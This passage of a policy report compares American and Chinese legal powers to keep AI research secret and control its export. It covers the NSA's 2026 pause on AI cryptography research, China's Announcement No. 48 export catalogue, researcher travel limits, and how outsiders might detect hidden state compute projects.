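Even so, a law against publishing code-breaking results would face serious constitutional objections, because a paper explaining a weakness in an algorithm is closer to ordinary speech than a computer program is. The government's best answer would be that a practical attack on widely used encryption could cause enormous harm within days, which might persuade a judge in an extreme case. The government would have a better chance of defending restrictions on publishing model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to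 Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

### Whether the pause protects anyone

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that the NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that code-breaking research is a "huge national security issue" and that officials are right to decide who sees what and when.

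Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort will fail because foreign AI companies are free to do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Geller reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) that major companies and independent experts believe the controls would harm national security.

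These arguments partly address different risks. A pause reduces theft, since China cannot steal a method that nobody has worked out, but it does nothing about independent discovery, which is Soghoian's concern. How much the pause helps therefore depends on how close Chinese developers are. One of Reuters's sources said that it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has already used up about two thirds of the American lead in this area. Other estimates of the gap are as long as nine months, and none of them measures cryptography in particular.

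The delay would be most valuable if it lasted until people had switched to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what they found, yet they don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Banks and hospitals with older equipment will probably take years longer. A pause of a few months is too short to cover that period. It can protect messages that an adversary has already recorded only by keeping them unread until they matter less.

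A pause can also hurt defenders. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried to break it and failed, and AI models may now be among the best tools for trying. Most of the new standards have had far less testing than the old ones. If the pause also covers them, the world will be rushing to adopt algorithms that the leading American developers have stopped testing.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so learning of a new weakness early would let it exploit the weakness before anyone else could fix it. In this case it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which counts in its favour. But it did not identify the affected algorithms, and outsiders cannot check what else it does with the findings.

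A clearance rule would also shut out many of the companies' foreign experts, as a born-secret law for AI would. One of Reuters's sources said some cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

### Why a request can be enough

To restrict code-breaking research by law, Congress would have to define which mathematics the law covered and pass it after months of debate, and other countries would learn from the debate that American companies had found something. The NSA needed to persuade only three companies, and it was already talking to them. Both sides knew which projects it meant, so it did not have to write a definition. It could change the request the next day if a model made a new discovery.

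The companies also had reasons to agree. Some of their researchers probably share the government's concerns, since the companies reported the findings themselves. But the companies sell to the government, and they had seen officials threaten Anthropic in February and restrict its models in June. Outsiders cannot tell how much of their cooperation comes from conviction and how much from fear.

A government request is harder to challenge in court than an order. To sue, someone must show that the government harmed them, and a company that agreed to pause its work is unlikely to claim that. Its researchers cannot easily sue either, because an employer may cancel a project or refuse to publish the results for almost any reason. The framework adds a smaller obstacle, because the June executive order says it creates no rights enforceable in court.

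American courts can treat informal pressure as censorship. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers and distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court ruled that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, although the commission had no power to ban anything. In 2024 the court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf.

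It is hard to prove that the government caused a company to suppress speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, another 2024 case, people whose posts had disappeared from social media sued over the government's contacts with the platforms. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. A cryptographer whose paper Google declined to release would face the same problem, because the evidence would be in private conversations between Google and the NSA, some of them probably classified.

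When the government relies on requests, it gives up the power to punish anyone who ignores them. An Anthropic researcher who had no clearance and published a finding against the company's wishes might lose her job and be sued for breaking her contract, but without a new law, prosecutors would struggle to charge her with revealing a government secret. Universities and small startups have made no promise to the NSA, and more of them will be able to do the same research as the best models become cheaper to copy.

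## China's 2026 controls on AI models and researchers

In 2026 the Chinese government made it harder to move AI technology, companies and researchers out of the country. It forced Meta to unwind its purchase of the start-up Manus, introduced exit rules for AI staff and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These measures control what crosses the border. They do not make AI research a state secret, and people inside China can still share the same information with each other.

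### Travel approval and the Manus case

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information there. In 2026 leading staff at private AI companies reportedly began to need approval to travel abroad. The State Secrets Law requires such approval only for people whose jobs involve state secrets, and most of these staff do not have such jobs.

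The Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 gives officials another way to stop researchers from leaving China. A ministry may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave if it decides that the trip might endanger national security or interests, and it does not have to show that the traveller knows a state secret. Officials may rarely need this power, because a researcher who travels against her employer's wishes can lose her job.

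The Manus case was about a company leaving China. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. A Chinese team launched the agent in March 2025 and then moved the company's headquarters to Singapore. That December, Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal.

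The order is well established, but its legal basis is less certain. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an unofficial digest of Chinese AI news, reports findings that Manus had developed its core technology in China, that it handled huge amounts of user data, and that the Singapore company had not finished separating from its affiliates in Beijing. It also reports that the agency cited rules on security reviews of foreign investment, on technology exports and on sending data abroad.

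At its launch, Manus's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the company had not trained a frontier model of its own. If the digest is right, Beijing was protecting software that a Chinese team had built around other companies' models. The case also showed that founders cannot put technology beyond Beijing's reach just by registering the company abroad.

### The summer talks and the September exit rules

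In June 2026 officials began private talks with AI companies about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a report based on two unnamed people involved in the discussions. They said the Commerce Ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about limits on sending key training data abroad and on letting foreigners download model weights. Foreign customers would still have been able to use the models online. The ministry also wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's best start-ups. Some in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's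 *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

In July, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

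In early July, *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026) described the talks as little more than a rumour. The proposal the government published in October partly confirms what the unnamed people said, since it came from the Commerce Ministry and did not restrict online access. But it did not keep the best models in China or stop foreigners from downloading weights. Officials may have dropped those options after the companies objected, or may never have seriously considered them.

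Exit rules for AI staff came into force on 15 September, a month before the export proposal. Officials have reportedly extended the restrictions to their families. The likely purpose is to keep researchers from emigrating, since an engineer whose family has to stay in China will probably come home after a conference. Secrecy alone would not explain the extension, because most spouses and children know nothing about how to train a model.

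### Announcement No. 48

Since 2001, China has published a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology. They can export technologies outside the catalogue without one but must register the contract, as the Commerce Ministry explained when it revised the catalogue in 2025. The catalogue has covered some AI since 2020, when the Chinese government added technology for personalised recommendations while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok.

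On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a much larger addition of 40 technologies in *Announcement No. 48* (2026). The proposal would prohibit 14 of them and restrict the other 26. Twenty-three concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest cover biomedicine and solar power.

| Status | What an exporter needs | AI examples in the draft |
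|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nothing makes the export legal | Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code; core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; high-performance agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Restricted | A licence, which is automatic in some cases | Large models that meet any of three tests; using AI to help find software vulnerabilities |
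| Not listed | Registration of the contract | Most AI technology, according to the ministry |

The ban on models trained on sensitive data might affect more developers than it seems to. The draft's term is "core data", according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). China's Data Security Law uses it for data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A developer that trained its model only on public web pages should be safe, but one that licensed records from a state bank or a hospital network might have to ask the authorities whether any of them count as core data.

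The two cyber entries are also hard to separate. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code but only restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, and a leading general-purpose model can do both. If officials applied the first entry to any model that can write malware, they could prohibit exports of nearly every frontier model. They probably mean specialised tools, because otherwise the separate rules for large models would have little purpose.

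A large model would be restricted if it met any one of these tests:

1. Its developer used 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more to train it.
2. It has 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) or more.
3. It ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first number is the same as the threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting order, but the second test will probably matter more for Chinese developers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). A model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 8 trillion tokens. But many large Chinese models are sparse, meaning that they use only a small share of their parameters at a time. If a model with 2 trillion parameters used 50 billion of them for each token, training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9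 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is less than a tenth of the first threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its size.

Some Chinese models are already this large. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as examples, though the draft itself names no models.

The ranking test covers smaller models that are unusually good. It also adjusts automatically as models improve, whereas the other two thresholds will cover more and more ordinary models unless the ministries raise them. The Commerce Ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue but has not committed to a timetable.

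### What exporters have to do already

Most of Announcement No. 48 is a proposal, but one part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. The duty applies in these cases:

1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. A company licenses technology in China for use abroad.
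3. The technology stays in China, but a foreign entity becomes its owner or gains control over it.
4. The ministry has expressly required registration for some other reason.

The third case would cover much of what happened with Manus. A Beijing start-up that hands control of a listed technology to a new parent company in Singapore must now register the change, even if it has not yet found an American buyer. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

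Companies must report who is exporting the technology, who is receiving it, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. The announcement only requires them to register. It does not make them wait for permission, and it gives officials no grounds for refusing.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have changed it since then or when they will adopt it. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must keep registering.

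### Online access and technology that is already public

A company is exporting a model if restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson, a company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface is not exporting it, because the weights stay on the company's own computers. The spokesperson said that small versions that run on a customer's device are also outside the controls, but that a company needs an export licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad. The licence can be automatic if the risk is fairly low, for instance if the company uses its own cloud service there.

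Suppose a German bank wants to use a Chinese developer's unpublished model. The developer does not need a licence if the bank uses the model through the developer's website, but probably needs an ordinary one if the bank's security rules require it to run the model on its own servers. Under China's existing rules on technology trade, commerce officials have 30 working days to review a licence application with the science authorities. The developer may negotiate seriously with the bank only after that review. Officials then have another 15 working days to decide on the signed contract, so the bank might well choose a different supplier.

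China's draft would let an American use the best Chinese model but could stop her from owning a copy. The American order of June 2026 took the opposite approach and stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models online.

The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. If a developer has posted a model's weights, foreigners can keep downloading them, and the developer does not need a licence to help a foreign company install them. Unpublished training code and data, and the next version of the model, could still be restricted.

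### A laboratory that wants to publish a top-ten model

Suppose a private laboratory in Shenzhen has trained a model that it expects to rank in the world's top ten and wants to post the weights for anyone to download. The exemption for public technology does not yet cover the weights, because they are not public until the laboratory posts them.

The laboratory first has to decide whether the model is on the list, because the ministry leaves that judgment to exporters. Size and training computation are easy to check, but ranking is harder because the laboratory has to predict how an unreleased model will compare with its competitors. Different rankings test different abilities, and the ministry does not name one in its public explanation. A cautious laboratory would register if unsure, because registering takes little effort and a wrong guess could annoy the ministry that will later decide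 on its licences.

At present, the laboratory only has to register. Open-source licences normally let people anywhere use the weights, so a release fits the category of technology licensed for use abroad. The form suits such a release poorly because it requires a recipient, a destination and an expected value, and the laboratory does not know who will download the model and charges nothing for it.

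On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that registration can be quick, but a small laboratory might wait longer. Both companies are famous, and officials had an interest in showing within days that open releases could continue.

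ChinaTechNews also describes the registrations as an approval, which goes further than the announcement. In practice, registration and approval could be hard to tell apart, because a laboratory whose registration stays incomplete for two months would probably not publish its model, even if no rule expressly forbade it.

Once the revised catalogue takes effect, the laboratory will need a licence. The Commerce Ministry has said that open-source releases of AI technology will qualify for automatic licences or similar treatment, so that companies can export almost as soon as they apply. For goods, Chinese trade law has required officials to grant an automatic licence to anyone who properly applies. If the same rule applies to AI models, the licence will mainly give the government advance notice of releases. If officials can refuse a licence, they will be able to block the release of any leading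 open-weight model.

The laboratory could not get any licence if its model was on the prohibited list. A model trained on core data could not leave China, even if the government strongly supported open source. The Commerce Ministry also runs a separate system for technology with both civilian and military uses. The official notice of the 2025 revision directs such technology to that system, and many frontier models could arguably qualify. The ministry has not promised automatic licences under that system.

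If officials refused a licence, Chinese rules on technology trade would let the laboratory ask for an administrative review or sue, whereas a company can challenge a state secrets decision only within the secrecy system. A lawsuit would still be unlikely to succeed, because Chinese courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. A private company also has strong reasons not to sue the ministry that licenses its exports.

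The laboratory could avoid the procedure by keeping the weights private and selling access online, but users could then no longer run and change the model themselves, which is the main attraction of an open-weight model. With automatic licences, the paperwork is unlikely to change many laboratories' plans. If licensing became slow, keeping models closed would be the easiest way for a Chinese company to reach foreign customers.

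### Beijing's reasons and its critics

The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. It argues that other major economies already control such exports, and that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI-written malware to attack power grids, defence companies or government systems. The controls are meant to keep AI "under human control". Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) add that China used to rely on importing technology but now also exports a great deal, so it needs to keep its export-control list up to date.

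These reasons justify the entry on malicious code fairly well but are less convincing for large models. If the danger is that terrorists might obtain a powerful model, it makes little sense to grant automatic licences for open-weight releases, which anyone can download. It would be safer to allow sales to a German bank and stop the public release.

The draft makes more sense if the government mainly wants to keep valuable technology and companies from leaving China without its knowledge. This would explain why the draft covers changes of ownership and chip design as well as models. It also fits the reported concern in July about Western buyers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington.

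The main criticism is that the controls could hurt Chinese developers abroad. ChinaTechNews reports concerns that companies will find it harder to take their models overseas, just as foreign developers are turning to those models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. This concern is premature for open-weight releases, which would get the easiest treatment under the draft. It is more serious for companies that want to install unpublished models for foreign customers, and for founders who hope to sell to a foreign buyer.

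A further worry is that the ministries could later end automatic licences for the most capable models. They would not need to design a new system, because developers will be used to reporting their releases by the time the catalogue takes effect. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advised against taking every future release for granted.

### How export and travel controls can still hide AI work

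Restricting a technology does not classify it, so an engineer at one Chinese company can explain a restricted method to a friend at another unless her employer treats it as a trade secret. The exit rules limit where she can travel but do not make her work secret either.

Foreigners could still learn much less about Chinese AI if fewer companies released weights. Anyone with the weights can test a model for dangerous abilities, remove its safeguards to see what they were blocking and study how it works inside. Someone who uses the model online sees only its answers, and the company can see the questions, block the user or change the model between tests. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urges policymakers to base decisions on detailed knowledge of how people use Chinese open-weight models, which now have users around the world. This would be harder to learn if the models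 ran only on the developers' servers.

Travel limits affect information that researchers rarely write down. Over dinner at a conference, someone might mention that an approach failed, that her company is short of chips or that a rival's published result is hard to reproduce. Foreign researchers can still read Chinese papers and meet people in China, but they will have fewer of these conversations if leading staff do not travel abroad. Outsiders could also mistake a researcher's absence for a sign of a secret project when an official was just slow to approve the trip.

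Foreign investors are another source of information. Before they buy shares, they usually ask to see a start-up's accounts, plans and key contracts, and some later get a seat on its board. Since the Manus case, foreign funds have to worry that they may never be able to sell their shares to an American company, and founders who want to avoid trouble may prefer Chinese money. Foreigners would then know less about which start-ups are growing and what they are building.

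Under the same controls, the Chinese government learns more about AI, because companies must now report planned transfers of listed technologies. The government has no duty to publish these reports, and the news about DeepSeek and MiniMax came from a social media account rather than a public register. Foreign intelligence services can recover some of the lost information by spying, but academics, journalists and independent safety testers cannot.

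## The two systems side by side

Chinese secrecy law covers private AI research more easily than American law, but the US government has more ways to control AI without using a secrecy law. The table compares the main instruments. "Private information" means information a company produced without government money, contracts or data.

| Instrument | Reaches private information? | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Compensation | Court review | Known use on AI |
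|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: State Secrets Law | Yes | A leak might harm national security or interests | State organs and bodies they authorise | 30, 20 or 10 years, or indefinite | None for companies | None provided | No public case on a private result |
| China: secret patents | Yes, if the inventor files | National security or other major interests | Civilian or defence patent office | Until officials lift secrecy | Paid on defence patents | Unclear | No public case |
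| China: National Intelligence Law | Yes | A request for help | Intelligence agencies | None stated | Unclear for information | No independent court | No public case |
| China: export catalogue | Yes, when it leaves the country | Transfer of a listed technology | Commerce Ministry | None | None | Possible, but unlikely to succeed | Registration since October 2026 |
| US: classification order | No | Expected damage to national security | Authorised officials | Normally 10 years, at most 25, with exceptions | None | Limited | Classified tests and contract work |
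| US: Invention Secrecy Act | Yes, if the inventor files | Disclosure would harm national security | Defence agencies | One year, renewable without limit | Yes, if patentable | Only over compensation so far | None identified |
| US: Atomic Energy Act | Yes, on nuclear subjects | The subject of the information | Nobody, because secrecy is automatic | Until declassified | For some inventions | When the government seeks an injunction | Voluntary tests of Claude |
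| US: Defense Production Act | Yes, through reports and orders | A government order | The president or an agency | Congress must renew the Act | Payment for orders | Yes | Reporting rule in 2023, threat in 2026 |
| US: classified contracts | Only work tied to the contract | The company signs | Contracting agency | As for other classified information | The contract price | Contract disputes | Several frontier developers |
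| US: export orders | Yes, when a foreigner would receive it | A government order | Commerce Department | None | None | Narrow | Two Claude models, for 18 days |
| US: informal requests | Yes | A request | White House or NSA | None | None | Very hard to obtain | GPT-5.6 release, cryptography pause |

Most of the known cases of either government using these powers on AI are American. This does not prove that the US government uses them more often, because American companies can usually talk about what the government did to them, while Chinese companies often cannot.

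### One discovery under both governments

Suppose two private laboratories, one in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou, find the same method for training a model that is small enough to run on a drone but plans almost as well as a frontier model. Each laboratory used its own money, data and chips. Any army would want the method, but both laboratories want to publish it to attract researchers and customers.

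In the first week, the San Francisco laboratory could post its paper. No law requires it to tell the government first. If officials heard about the paper beforehand, they could ask the laboratory to wait. The Commerce Department could order it to keep the unpublished method from foreigners, including its own foreign staff. The government would need a judge's order to stop publication altogether. A judge might grant a few days' delay to hear the arguments, but the government would have no statute written for this situation and would face the presumption against prior restraint. Once the paper was public, an injunction would achieve very little.

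The Hangzhou laboratory's duties would begin before any official had heard of the method. If its managers thought a leak could weaken China's defence, they would have to protect the method and report it, which means holding back the paper. They could say they thought the method was ordinary engineering, but this is hard to believe of something so useful on a drone. If they published on the first day, officials could no longer classify the method but could still investigate the people who published it. The secrecy agency would largely decide whether the method had been a secret.

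Within a month, American officials could offer to buy rights in the San Francisco laboratory's method, which would let them classify it, or to pay for further work under a classified contract. The laboratory could refuse both and publish. But if its lawyers had already applied for a patent, a defence agency could demand a secrecy order, and withdrawing the application would not end the order. Officials could also use the Defense Production Act to demand a report on the method, but this would not stop the laboratory from publishing the method. The laboratory could take the dispute to a court, a newspaper or a member of Congress. If the government were already a customer, though, the laboratory might prefer to agree, given what happened to Anthropic in February.

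In Hangzhou, officials could classify the method in about a month. The laboratory could then object within the secrecy system. It might argue that the method was a trade secret, which officials may not classify, or that rivals were so close to the same discovery that nobody could control its spread. It would have to keep the method secret during the dispute. Even if it won, its leading researchers might need permission to travel abroad.

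Within a year, Congress could pass a law covering such methods, although the San Francisco laboratory would probably have published by then. If the laboratory had received a secrecy order, the agency could renew it, and the laboratory could petition against it, claim compensation and perhaps challenge its constitutionality. The Hangzhou laboratory would by now need approval to share a classified method with another Chinese company or use it abroad. If the San Francisco laboratory had published the same method in the third month, Chinese officials would be supposed to declassify it early. If nobody else found the method, it could stay secret for decades.

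All of this assumes that the laboratory wants to publish. If it preferred to keep the method secret and sell drone software, neither government would need to act, and the public in both countries would learn nothing about the method. The Hangzhou laboratory would still have to tell its government about the method, while the San Francisco laboratory might not have to tell anyone.

### Three views of the greater danger

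In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and describes Chinese laboratories as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. This comes close to the common Western view that China is the greater risk. The paper is mainly about what an authoritarian government would do with frontier AI, and Anthropic competes with the companies it describes, but the argument extends easily to secrecy. Chinese officials can classify a private result, the company cannot challenge them in court, and no opposition party or independent newspaper can make them explain the decision. In 1978, newspaper coverage probably helped end an American secrecy order on a university invention within two months. A Chinese researcher in that position today would have to persuade the secrecy agency.

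Some research on cheating starts from the same assumption. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China control AI jointly. In it, American leaders make only good choices, while other countries try to cheat whenever it suits them. The group set it up this way to show what a good American plan could achieve. Its estimates of secret projects therefore cover what China might hide and are not evidence that the United States would behave honestly.

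Hardly anyone explicitly defends the opposite view, that the United States is the greater danger. The best evidence for it comes from Americans who want more secrecy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the country could set up and secure a national project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), drawing on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants to stop China from stealing model weights, complains that American laboratories compare their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of "key national defense projects". If Washington took this advice, the world's most capable models could become classified, within a system that already employs huge numbers of people with clearances.

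The United States also has far more computing power to hide. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* cites an Epoch AI estimate that America has about three quarters of the world's computing power and China 15%. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China focuses more on efficient models and on getting people to use AI, partly because it is short of computing power and capital. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that at the end of 2025 China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips, out of about 22 million worldwide. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore have used about 5% of China's computing power but less than 1% of America's. Washington could set aside that much far more easily without commercial developers noticing a shortage.

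Another view is that companies hide more than either government. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that frontier companies already use new models internally, sometimes long before releasing them. Companies may also have good reasons never to release their best models, since one that speeds up AI research could be worth more to its developer as a private advantage than as a product. They need no law, official or budget to keep such models secret. Stix and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that there was no governance of internal use, whereas the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries have strict rules on handling dangerous products before they reach the market.

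Those who disagree are partly addressing different questions. A government may have the legal power to hide a project but never use it, and a secret project may still be easy to find.

### Legal capacity and the type of government

*Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) scores up to 149 countries on transparency by how many of 228 economic and social statistics each one reported to the World Bank. It cites earlier findings that autocracies that disclose more are more likely to fall to mass protest but tend to have fewer coups. An autocratic leader's incentive to disclose therefore depends on whether protests or coups are the greater worry.

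This is only weak evidence that China is more likely to hide AI work. The index ends in 2015 and covers subjects such as national accounts, not military research. A government could publish all its trade figures on time and still run a secret weapons programme.

Democracies keep many secrets too. In *Democracy Declassified*, the political scientist Michael Colaresi describes the dilemma that letting officials decide what to hide from a rival also prevents citizens from checking what those officials do. The power to classify contributed to Watergate, and to domestic spying in France, Norway and Canada. He concludes that democracies can keep secrets and still deter abuse if they have good oversight institutions.

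But legislators have to want to use those institutions. Hernes, who once headed Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, wrote in a review of the book that politicians and citizens in all democracies tend to leave covert operations to others, and that "the wish to be in the know is not all that great". Senator Warren, at least, has asked to see the Pentagon's AI contracts.

China's government therefore has more legal power than the American government to hide private AI research. The difference is much smaller for government-funded research, which both countries can classify. The main American safeguard for that research is congressional oversight, which depends on a few legislators with limited time and technical knowledge.

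### What companies and governments hide now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their leading models as of May 2025. It was the first edition to include Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba, together with Meta, averaged 30 out of 100. The group averages imply that Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI scored about 40, while xAI scored 14. American companies did slightly better overall, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Developers in general were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release.

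The index probably makes DeepSeek and Alibaba look more secretive than they are about what their models can do, because releasing a model's weights earns only one point out of 100, even though it lets outside researchers test the model. The sample is also incomplete. Zhipu did not reply to the researchers and Baidu declined to take part, but so did Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves.

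The Chinese military is also less secretive than one might expect. Probasco and colleagues call its requests for AI "strikingly explicit", even on sensitive subjects such as space, cyber operations and psychological warfare. They think the military publishes so much detail because it wants to attract commercial suppliers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of these documents from three years. It concludes that the military is buying advanced American chips, as well as models distilled from American ones (trained on their output). Washington is trying to prevent such purchases, so their appearance in published documents suggests that Chinese officials don't hide everything they legally could.

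Models that companies use internally are harder to study. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 people gave a clear opinion on whether developers would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected developers to keep them internal, and four expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would keep their large models and sell smaller ones distilled from them. Others thought that the need for revenue, employee leaks and a habit of boasting would make companies more open. These are predictions from a small group rather than evidence of what companies have done.

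The cryptography findings of 2026 are a better example. Anthropic and OpenAI made them with unreleased models, and the NSA knew of their progress months before the public did.

Few laws require companies to tell the public about such models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds that companies do not have to disclose the vast majority of the information that would show how far they have automated their own research. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are not public.

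Company secrecy therefore seems to hide more from the public today than Chinese or American secrecy law does, at least for research that companies pay for themselves. But company secrets usually don't last as long as state secrets, which can outlast everyone who worked on them. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model normally wants to sell something based on it within months, and its engineers may take much of what they know to a competitor.

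### Whether outsiders would find a hidden project

Cooling equipment is one of the best clues to a large AI facility. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need around 10 megawatts of power. Removing the heat they give off would take cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much larger buildings. In one test, software analysing satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

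A government that wanted to hide a large site could put it underground. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much. A state could therefore run the cluster off the public grid. Inspectors might detect the digging but be unable to tell whether it was for a data center.

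*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100s under the sea, where they would be much harder to detect once in place. But large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult under water. The cost would also make sense only for a state that cared mainly about concealment. A disused mine would be more practical, according to the paper, because technicians could reach the chips and the builders could pretend to be mining.

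Private analysts can now find information that only governments once had. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how images from the company Planet exposed China's new missile silos. Analysts can study American sites in the same way, but even in the United States they miss some. Epoch AI told TechSpot that some American data centers are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. Finding a data center may not reveal who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that deals to rent computing power to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are "sometimes secret".

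Chips are a separate clue to hidden data centers, which need hardware that somebody made and sold. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The largest alleged case involved servers equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, more than enough for a large secret cluster if they all reached one place.

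Smuggled chips are better evidence of evading American export rules than of a secret Chinese project. Selling them is legal inside China, and in 2024 American reporters found dozens of dealers offering them, often in lots of a few hundred. The chips are probably spread among many ordinary companies, but they would still make a Chinese project harder to find because nobody outside China has a reliable list of who bought them. Outsiders also don't fully know who owns the chips in other countries. Of the 4.5 million AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* could not trace to a particular company, about 1.1 million were in Chinese hands and 3.4 million had other owners.

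The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence, according to a reader who quotes the estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before an agreement with Washington and that American officials enforce the agreement competently. The group calculates that a project with about 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. It says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain. Without an agreement, American inspectors would have no right to enter Chinese data centers, so China could hide more.

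The easiest place to hide a training run is probably a known data center, because the owner only has to describe the work as something else, without building anything or smuggling chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors should be suspicious of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a facility's electricity use can reveal disguised training. Given enough time, this would catch most runs, but one version of the test would miss some however long inspectors watched. It also works only if the owner lets someone measure the power.

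This method of hiding suits the United States better than China in one respect, because a secret run would be a smaller share of a much larger industry. But the run would involve a private cloud company, its customers and its engineers, any of whom might talk. Chinese officials would find it easier to keep such people quiet.

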